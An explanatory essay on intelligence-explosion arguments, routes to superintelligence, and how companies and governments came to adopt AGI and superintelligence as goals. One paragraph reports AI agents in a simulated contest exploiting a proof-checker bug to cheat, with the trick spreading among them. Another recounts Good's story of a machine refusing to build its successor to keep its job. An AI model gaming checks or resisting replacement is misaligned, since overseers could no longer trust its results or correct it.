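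B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied that engineers who could build such a machine could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no calculation. His guess is plausible if extra hardware makes a machine smarter, but Vinge's example of a dog's mind, which might never reach human insight however fast it ran, is a reason to doubt that it always does.

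The second step is hard to dispute, but the third depends on whom the machine is compared with. Good's machine surpasses any individual, but thousands of engineers in many companies design computers, using software, factories and decades of accumulated knowledge. To speed up progress greatly, the machine would have to add a lot to what this whole industry can do, either by being far better than the people in it or by running in many copies. An AI system could therefore meet Good's definition without starting an intelligence explosion.

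A series of improvements is not enough for the fourth step, because the gains may shrink. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never reaches 22 per cent. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), restated Good's argument as a question about the returns from reinvesting intelligence in designing more intelligence.

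Good also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. He called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought this condition was unrealistic, and wrote that the machine would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

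### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence, one of which is Good's idea of a machine that improves itself. Several routes could operate together, and progress on one could speed up the others.

| Route | How it would work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers train larger models on more data with more computing power | Good data may run out; chips and energy may cost too much |
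| New methods | Researchers find ways to learn that need less data, computing power or energy | Nobody can predict breakthroughs, and new ideas may get harder to find |
| Groups of AI agents | Many AGIs work together like a company or a market | Every extra agent uses computing power, and large groups are hard to coordinate |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems help to develop better AI systems | Experiments and chip-making take time; developers may be unable to test the results |

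Only scaling has a long record on which to base forecasts. It also faces the best-known obstacle: developers may run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models can produce more text, but training repeatedly on unfiltered output can make them worse. Genewein and colleagues think careful selection may avoid this. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. Each round of search found better moves than the program would have chosen without searching, and the program then learned from those moves. This method is harder to use in subjects that have no signal as clear as a win or a loss to show which answers are better.

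Recursive improvement can happen in three ways, which Genewein and colleagues compare with human evolution. An AI system can improve the code or chips of its successors, much as genes changed the human brain. It can leave behind proofs, software and other results that later systems use or learn from, as people do with books. Or a group of systems can divide the work and reinvest the time this saves. They point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

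Genewein and colleagues describe one possible limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mostly from text in which people have already put the world into concepts. They think a model trained on just as much text, all of it from before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without the ideas of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. But Einstein inherited those ideas, and no individual got from pre-Newtonian science to relativity alone. The example therefore shows how much a model, like a person, needs the work of a civilisation. A fairer comparison would let many copies of the model run experiments and build on one another's results for a long time. Even then, the experiments could go no faster than the chemical or biological processes they studied.

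Developers also need a way to tell whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. If a self-improvement loop depended on such a checker, measured progress could be enormous while the systems got better only at cheating.

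Finally, governments or the public might decide to slow AI down after an accident or large job losses, though competition between companies and between countries would discourage this. The report concludes that reaching ASI "within the next decade or two cannot easily be dismissed". Pethokoukis (2026), in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, picks out this passage as the good news. The claim is deliberately weak, since the report also accepts that progress could stall before AGI.

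### When do more copies make a greater intelligence?

Suppose that AI models stop improving once they reach the level of an average person, and that their developers can afford to run 1,000 copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. In their estimate, each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, spending rises to 2.5 times the previous year's level, and better algorithms make the same computing power go three times as far. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, developers could run 10,000 copies after one year and 100 million after five. In the fifth year, they could instead run a million copies at a hundred times the original speed.

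The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year.

| Growth per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,000 | 27,000 | 243,000 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 25 times | 25,000 | 15.6 million | 9.8 billion |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, considers it plausible that computing power, data and efficiency will keep growing at recent rates for five years. It also shows that those rates are unusual. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, while mobile phone use only doubled each year at its fastest, in the 1980s. Such precedents offer little help in judging how long the growth can last.

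Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of fast copies would not amount to ASI. But whether copies add up to a greater intelligence depends on the task. If the task is to read 100 million documents, 100 million copies just finish it sooner. Other tasks include steps that must happen in order. Suppose a project would take one worker 100 years, including 10 years of such steps. At that worker's speed, even 100 million copies would need at least 10 years. A million copies running a hundred times faster would use the same computing power as those 100 million, but could finish in about five weeks.

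Copies can also solve problems that each copy would usually fail to solve alone, provided someone can recognise a correct answer. If one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, and the attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts have a better than 99.99 per cent chance of finding at least one, which a proof checker can then pick out. But if no copy has any chance of finding the proof, more attempts won't help, which was Vinge's point about the dog.

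Many questions have answers that can't be checked, so a group of AI copies might have to vote. If each of 101 copies has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Identical copies may all make the same mistake, in which case the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. If each copy is right only 40 per cent of the time and they err independently, voting makes the group much worse than any member.

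Human groups avoid some of these problems because their members know different things. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of groups to dividing the work and specialising. They think today's AI groups gain mainly from dividing the work, since their specialists are often the same general model with different instructions. It is an open question whether a group of near-identical models can gain as much from specialising as human groups do.

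A hundred million average adults with no training could not design a jet engine, even if they talked all day. Given ten years to study, some would become metallurgists and others experts on airflow, and together they might succeed. A hundred million AGIs could probably do the same if they could keep what they learned and pass it on. If, like GPT-5, they could not retain what they learned, they would need some other way to build up specialist knowledge. Without one, they would mostly do more of the work that average people can already do.

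### The objections to an explosion

The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that it rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported.

Thorstad's main target is Bostrom, who treated the speed of improvement as the effort applied to improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom supposed that intelligence had been doubling every 18 months with steady human effort. If so, recalcitrance must have been falling as systems improved, and progress would accelerate sharply once AI systems supplied the effort themselves. According to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of his paper, Thorstad replies that hardware has doubled at about that rate but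 intelligence has not. Fifty years of exponentially better chips have brought diminishing returns, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

Chess partly supports him. Because of combinatorial explosion, playing strength has tended to rise in steady steps while computing power multiplied. But whether this counts as slow growth depends on the scale. On the Elo scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady growth in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what a "doubling" of it would be.

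Progress could speed up even if each improvement is harder to make than the last. Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's ability, by whatever measure, takes 18 months. The time the next doubling takes depends on how fast the difficulty grows compared with the research effort that better systems supply.

| Effort needed for each doubling | Effort available after each doubling | Months for the first four doublings |
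|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Doubles | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 |
| Doubles | Triples | 18, 12, 8, 5.3 |
| Doubles | Doubles | 18, 18, 18, 18 |
| Triples | Doubles | 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 |

The first row matches Bostrom's assumption. In the second, progress still accelerates even though each doubling is harder than the last. Thorstad is right that advocates of an explosion must show that the world resembles one of the first two rows, and that past hardware growth does not show this. But his evidence of diminishing returns fits the second row as well as the fourth.

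François Chollet made a different objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain is only one part of intelligence, since most of what people can do depends on language, tools, books and other people. Billions of human brains have existed, and none has designed something more intelligent than itself. Civilisation as a whole might do so, but he regarded it as already a self-improving system, and it has not produced an intelligence explosion. He thought science makes roughly steady progress despite exponential growth in researchers and funding, because problems get harder and large communities are difficult to coordinate.

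This is a stronger form of the objection to Good's third step. If civilisation, rather than any individual, designs AI, a machine that merely surpasses individuals is the wrong thing to worry about. Yudkowsky replied the same year that brains still matter a lot, since chimpanzees have not built rockets and would not build them if given libraries. He thought human intelligence was plainly more general than a chimpanzee's, so something else could be more general than human intelligence.

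Another reply, suggested by figures from Genewein and colleagues, accepts Chollet's view of civilisation. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training those people took decades. If AI systems could do the research, growth in effective compute would allow an 18-fold increase in little more than a year, and a company could achieve it within hours by diverting computing power from other work. Copies of an AI system would also start with the books, tools and skills that civilisation has accumulated. This weakens the comparison with the history of science, in which the number of researchers could not grow tenfold every year. Adding researchers would not speed up the experiments, however, so the reply applies better to software than to building chip factories.

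*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit. Smartphone sales, for example, grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when most people who wanted a phone had one. Genewein and colleagues also expect AI capability to level off eventually, but they don't know where. If it levelled off just above the best human experts, the machines would meet Good's definition but might still be less capable than a large research organisation. A limit far above that level would come too late to keep humanity ahead.

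## How did AGI and superintelligence become the stated goals of companies and governments?

In 2010, few people outside the small AGI community would say publicly they wanted to build a machine with general intelligence. By 2026, building one was the official goal of several very large companies, and the US government had started calling all AI "Super Intelligence". The success of neural networks explains much of the change. It also made the work very expensive, and the companies funding the work wanted to know what they would own if it succeeded.

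### DeepMind

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes him stalling for a moment before telling the audience that he wanted to build "AGI". His first slide carried the logo of DeepMind, the company he was founding with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Nobody had mentioned the company in public before. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, mainly because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference.

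Hassabis rejected two existing approaches: writing down all the rules of thought by hand, and copying the brain's physical network. He thought the second was like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors. He proposed borrowing the brain's general methods instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep to learn from them.

DeepMind's business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis recalled in a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026) that by the first step he had meant building AGI, and that investors were "quite confused" by the plan. Legg said in a 2022 episode of the podcast *DeepMind* that AGI had been "lunatic fringe" when the company began, and that researchers would roll their eyes and walk away. Some of them later applied to DeepMind for jobs. Hassabis told Axios (2024) that "nobody was working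 on it, really", but people with little money or influence had been holding AGI conferences since 2008.

The company raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. It started with a program to play Pong, the simplest of the old Atari video games. The program received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen and had to work out how to control the bat. For what felt to Hassabis like six months, it did not win a single point, and he wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, and soon it was winning games. It learned from observations and rewards, much like the agents in Legg and Hutter's formula.

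Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Hassabis wanted Google's money and computers without giving up control. According to one of Hodson's anonymous sources, the companies signed an agreement that put any AGI DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, so the evidence for its terms is limited. If the account is right, the founders took AGI seriously enough to negotiate over who would control it, at a time when most of their field dismissed the idea.

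### OpenAI

Google's purchase helped to create OpenAI, its best-known competitor. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk a five-part plan for a laboratory that would try to create the first general AI. The exchange is an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (The Verge, 2026). Musk testified in that case that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

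OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its launch post, which The Next Web quoted at the time, used the older term "human-level AI". The founders expected that "in the extreme case" AI would match people at virtually every intellectual task, and thought it could do great good or great damage. The reported funding of nearly $1 billion was the amount pledged. Musk, one of the main backers, gave $38 million.

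Within a few years the founders decided they could not attract enough money and talent without a for-profit company. Musk wanted to control it. Altman testified that he and the others thought no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk left the board in 2018. That year OpenAI published its Charter, which used "AGI" instead of "human-level AI" and defined it in terms of work. Musk and Altman both had a stake in how the court saw these events, but the emails show that they discussed general AI privately before OpenAI existed.

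### How the aim became respectable

The founders of both companies were betting on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. When OpenAI (2019) announced its first deal with Microsoft, it listed an advance for every year since 2012:

- 2012: recognising images
- 2013: simple video games
- 2014: translation
- 2015: complex board games
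- 2016: speech synthesis
- 2017: generating images
- 2018: controlling robots
- 2019: writing text

Researchers had once needed a different kind of program for each of these problems, but now they were using the same basic method with more computing power. The networks learned most of what they needed from data, which weakened Lighthill's objection that people had to supply a program's knowledge. But the systems were still narrow, and OpenAI admitted that each one took "a lot of manual engineering for each well-defined task".

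DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Hodson reports that 280 million people watched and that experts had not expected such a result for another decade. The match was also good publicity for DeepMind, which relied on its owner to tolerate its losses, including £282 million in 2017.

Large language models made the goal easier to believe in, because one model could translate, summarise and write code without separate engineering for each task. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws", which showed that a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. This made the goal easier to fund, because investors could now expect a larger budget to produce a better model. The laws did not predict which abilities a better model would have, or whether those abilities would amount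 to AGI.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, then showed that the public wanted to use such models. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023 and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. Google DeepMind now describes its work as leading "ultimately" to AGI.

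### The AGI clause

OpenAI needed Microsoft's money in 2019 but had promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity, so it licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies" and gave Microsoft no commercial right to AGI itself. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would be the preferred partner for selling anything short of AGI, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saw licensing as a way to pay for building AGI.

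The contract therefore needed a definition of AGI, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's case. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that the definition used almost exactly the Charter's words. But in the 2019 announcement, Brockman had described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one human, each "to the world-expert level", like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. A machine could do most paid work without composing as well as Bach, so it could meet the contract's definition long before it met Brockman's. The system he described would also count as superintelligence under any definition that requires only that a machine surpass each individual person overall.

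The companies changed the terms several times.

| Agreement | Who decides that AGI exists | What Microsoft would then lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Any right to the AGI technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, but only once its systems can generate about $100 billion in profits | Any right to the AGI technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, some exclusive rights and access to research methods, but not the models |
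| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The 2019 wording favoured OpenAI because "most economically valuable work" can mean several things and OpenAI alone could decide when a system had met the standard. According to Fortune (2025), this gave OpenAI possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that its partner would declare AGI too early. Fortune's own summary of OpenAI's definition shows how easily the standard can change. It covers only "cognitive tasks", which excludes physical work such as plumbing, and requires a system only to match humans, so a system could meet it without meeting the definition in the contract.

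The profit threshold protected Microsoft by ensuring that it kept its rights at least until OpenAI was capable of paying its earliest investors what it owed them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits those investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. OpenAI had capped their returns, so the threshold was the amount needed to pay them in full.

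The threshold looked very distant in 2024. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The $100 billion was a total, but Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* treated it as profits in a single year and concluded, too strongly, that the partnership would last "basically forever". The reported wording also required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have used a forecast to argue that it had met the threshold before it had earned the money. Another source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI, in which case the clause had little effect before then.

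OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on October 28, 2025, as part of a reorganisation that left Microsoft with about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) said that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. It also became free to pursue AGI on its own or with others.

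These terms mostly favoured Microsoft, which no longer had to fear a sudden declaration of AGI and would keep the models whatever the panel decided. OpenAI gained Microsoft's support for the reorganisation and more freedom to work with other companies. OpenAI still had a reason to want an early verdict, and Microsoft a late one, because verification would end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue. In the announcement, the companies did not name the panel's members or explain how the panel would test a system.

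On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, "AGI definition and processes are unchanged." This was useful to Microsoft, whose shareholders might have wondered whether the Amazon partnership weakened its position. New backers also learned that OpenAI's existing obligations still applied. But the companies did not repeat the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it included the $100 billion.

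The clause disappeared two months later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break its contract with OpenAI. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the clause no longer applied.

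Both companies gained. A declaration of AGI would no longer interrupt OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft stopped giving OpenAI 20 per cent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on its own cloud. OpenAI got a limit on its total payments and could sell through any cloud company. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, but it still runs to 2032 and covers the models whatever they can do. OpenAI gave up the original purpose of the clause, which was to keep AGI out of a commercial licence.

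### From AGI to superintelligence

While the companies were renegotiating the meaning of AGI, their leaders began to talk more about superintelligence. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would sell nothing before then. Investors valued the company at about $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product.

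Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. The phrase is less exact than it sounds, since two thousand days from then would be in 2030 and five thousand in 2038. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was turning its attention to superintelligence. In June he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*.

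Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs that same month. He put Alexandr Wang in charge after Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Wang's company, Scale AI. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their own goals, but he gave no standard for deciding whether an assistant is superintelligent. Wang has since become more worried about what he is helping to build. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes his warning that people could hardly keep control of AI that improved itself without limits.

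Microsoft followed in November 2025, nine days after its new agreement with OpenAI left it free to pursue AGI. Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had run Microsoft's consumer AI business since 2024, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He wanted systems that would stay under human control and often specialise in one area, with medical diagnosis as an early example. A program that diagnosed diseases better than any doctor and did nothing else would be a superhuman narrow system on Morris and colleagues' grid, but not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

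Several things probably encouraged the change of language. Chatbots could already do much of what people had once imagined an AGI doing, so a company that wanted to sound ambitious needed a more distant goal. "Superintelligence" also had no role in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. And some leaders had come to dislike the older term:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that "AGI" was imprecise and had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype".
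- Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in February 2025 that for companies to claim an AGI milestone for themselves was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He proposed looking for world economic growth of 10 per cent a year instead.
- Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", since people used different definitions.

Their criticism of the term is reasonable, but at least two of them also had commercial reasons for it. When Nadella spoke, OpenAI could still have damaged Microsoft by declaring that it had achieved AGI. Altman was negotiating changes to the agreement that depended on the term. Replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" did not make the goal clearer, as Zuckerberg's and Suleyman's versions show.

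Google DeepMind kept the older term, AGI. Hassabis still used it at Stanford in 2026, though he also said that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity".

### How governments use the terms

Governments took up the language later, mostly in discussions of competition between countries. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The commission described AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. This is close to what Good called an ultraintelligent machine, and a much higher standard than the median adult, which some definitions of AGI use.

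On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which changed the executive branch's term for AI but not the concept. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the order's main instruction, which requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order also says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

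The order changes the name but, as Inside the Suits points out, defines Super Intelligence by the existing legal definition of AI until Congress decides otherwise. Federal law defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That includes an email program's spam filter, which now counts as Super Intelligence. As Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, a rule that applied to an agency's AI system before the order still applies under the new name, but anyone who manages such systems has to keep track of both sets of terms.

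The definition may change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition. Congress would have to pass the draft before it became law. Any version that required abilities beyond a human's would exclude nearly everything that agencies must now call "super intelligence".

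The order set no deadline for agencies to switch and did not require them to edit old documents. In early December, Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI". Trump had said that people who did not use the new term were "the enemy". On December 4, he defended the term as more accurate, saying the technology is "not artificial, it's super".

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. "Super Intelligence" in the title is the administration's name for AI in general, so a company that signed the Accord was not agreeing that superintelligence existed or that the company was trying to build it.

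It is hard to tell whether China's government has made AGI a goal, mainly because the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which includes ordinary language models. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking group, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to its risks. Some foreign readers took this as a commitment to build AGI, but it could equally have been a response to ChatGPT, which had appeared five months earlier. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet published in August 2025 is easier to interpret. Its numerical targets concern adoption, including the use of AI agents and smart devices at a rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and a country could reach both without having AGI.

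Chinese companies are more explicit about the goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said since 2023 that its aim is AGI. In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. Alibaba planned at the time to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. That September, Wu called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Altman had similarly shifted his stated goal from AGI to superintelligence eight months earlier.

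### A story for investors or a sincere aim?

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI works mainly as a story that attracts money and political influence. Ordinary hype is about a product expected soon, and investors lose interest when the product disappoints them. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some indefinite time. Nobody can check such a promise now, so it can keep attracting investment for decades.

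On this account, the lack of an agreed definition helps companies. A vague goal can appeal to an investor who wants profits, a scientist who wants cures and a general who wants weapons. Shifting dates also help, because AGI can seem close enough to justify spending now but far enough away that nobody has to deliver it. Belsunces Gonçalves points to OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest ever for a private technology company, and to Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres that Trump endorsed. Safe Superintelligence is an even clearer example, since its investors had only its founders and their goal to value.

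The early history of DeepMind is hard to explain this way. In 2010 the goal confused investors and embarrassed scientists, so a founder who only wanted money would have chosen a different one. Hassabis and his colleagues took no salary while the money was running out. Legg's forecasts also changed little as funding grew. In 2011 he gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, and in 2022 he gave about the same chance for around 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that changes in forecasts often reflect funding cycles and competition, which may be true of some company leaders but does not fit Legg.

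Private messages are better evidence of sincerity than speeches. Altman's 2015 email to Musk proposed general AI as the mission before there was a company to promote, although he was trying to persuade Musk, a wealthy potential backer, to support it. The original AGI clause is stronger evidence because it had a cost. OpenAI excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, which would have been worth more to Microsoft with AGI included.

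But sincere belief does not refute the argument about hype, which is about the effects of the promise and does not require anyone to be lying. Thiel seems to have believed in AGI as strongly as Hassabis did, and said in 2009 that his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. An investor and a founder who believe in AGI can still overestimate what they will achieve, and if their goal is vague, they may not discover the mistake.

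The claim that nobody can check the promises has become weaker since 2025, because companies have made many forecasts about particular abilities that people can compare with results, as Todd did. The promises about society remain much harder to test. Altman has predicted that the price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically, and Hassabis has talked about colonising the galaxy. Both forecasts depend on more than how capable AI becomes, and people will not be able to judge Hassabis's for a very long time.

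The later versions of the AGI clause partly support both readings. When large payments depended on the definition, the companies added a profit threshold, then a panel, and finally removed AGI from the contract. This suggests that the term was too vague for a contract, even though it could inspire employees and investors. OpenAI's leaders may still have believed in the goal but concluded that AGI would arrive gradually, with no single day on which Microsoft's rights could sensibly end. They also needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise the company and raise the money to keep building AGI.

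## Has AGI already been reached?

Four months after OpenAI and Microsoft took AGI out of their contract, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached it. Others had been saying since 2023 that much weaker systems were AGI. Whether they were right depends on both what the systems can do and what each person meant by AGI.

### The first claims

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an account of their experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model might have seen standard benchmarks during training, so the researchers made up unusual tasks. They asked for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line in rhyme, and for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. This version of GPT-4 could not process images, but it produced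 a crude, recognisable unicorn. When the researchers deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to restore it, the model placed it on the head.

Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They also found that it planned badly, made arithmetic mistakes and had no lasting memory, and they acknowledged that their method was "somewhat subjective and informal". Outsiders could not repeat the experiments exactly because OpenAI had changed the model before releasing it.

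Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig went further that October in an essay titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer that American engineers finished in 1945. ENIAC was far worse than later computers, but it could already be programmed for many kinds of calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way.

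Agüera y Arcas still thinks AGI has been reached. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes him as saying, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He thinks predicting the next word is a special task, because a system that can do it for any text must learn a lot about whatever the text describes. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still be able to play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models, which is why users can ask them to do almost anything.

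If AGI requires only a wide range of abilities, he is right, and AGI has existed for at least three years. But most definitions also require a system to perform tasks well, and Morris and colleagues objected to the 2023 essay for this reason.

### Language models in the Turing test

A chatbot named Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014 by convincing 10 of 30 judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, a persona that excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports a much more careful experiment with 284 participants, who were students and people recruited online. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to choose the human, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

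Jones and Bergen told some models to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements into questions.

| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
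| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona, interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real people it was competing against. Turing set a less demanding standard when he predicted that, by about 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the persona, when interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time, but ELIZA and GPT-4o did not.

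The persona made the game easier for the machine. People don't expect long or learned answers from a shy young person, so a model playing one can reveal less about itself. The conversations also lasted only five minutes, and many interrogators spent that time on small talk. Turing's sample questions, such as the request for a sonnet, would not necessarily have exposed GPT-4.5, but a long interview by an expert might have. The result is good evidence that a language model can hold a human-like conversation, but much weaker evidence that it could run a project or learn a trade.

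### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. It defined general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of mental ability, with people as the standard example. They argued that it was unfair to expect a machine to be free of mistakes or good at everything, since no person meets those standards. They also argued that a machine need not think as people do or be more intelligent than people.

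Chen and colleagues described three levels of evidence. The first was holding a conversation and doing school-level work, and the second was expert performance in several fields. They thought language models had reached both. The third was superhuman performance, such as revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they saw no reason to require because hardly any human could achieve it. They also denied that intelligence requires autonomy, since a system that only answers questions might still be intelligent.

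The argument by Chen and colleagues works well against critics who expect more of a machine than of a person, but less well for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as forming lasting memories. They could reply that Henry Molaison was still intelligent without that ability, but most people would not call his abilities typical of human intelligence.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. When a press briefing turned to whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI, Brockman answered, "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

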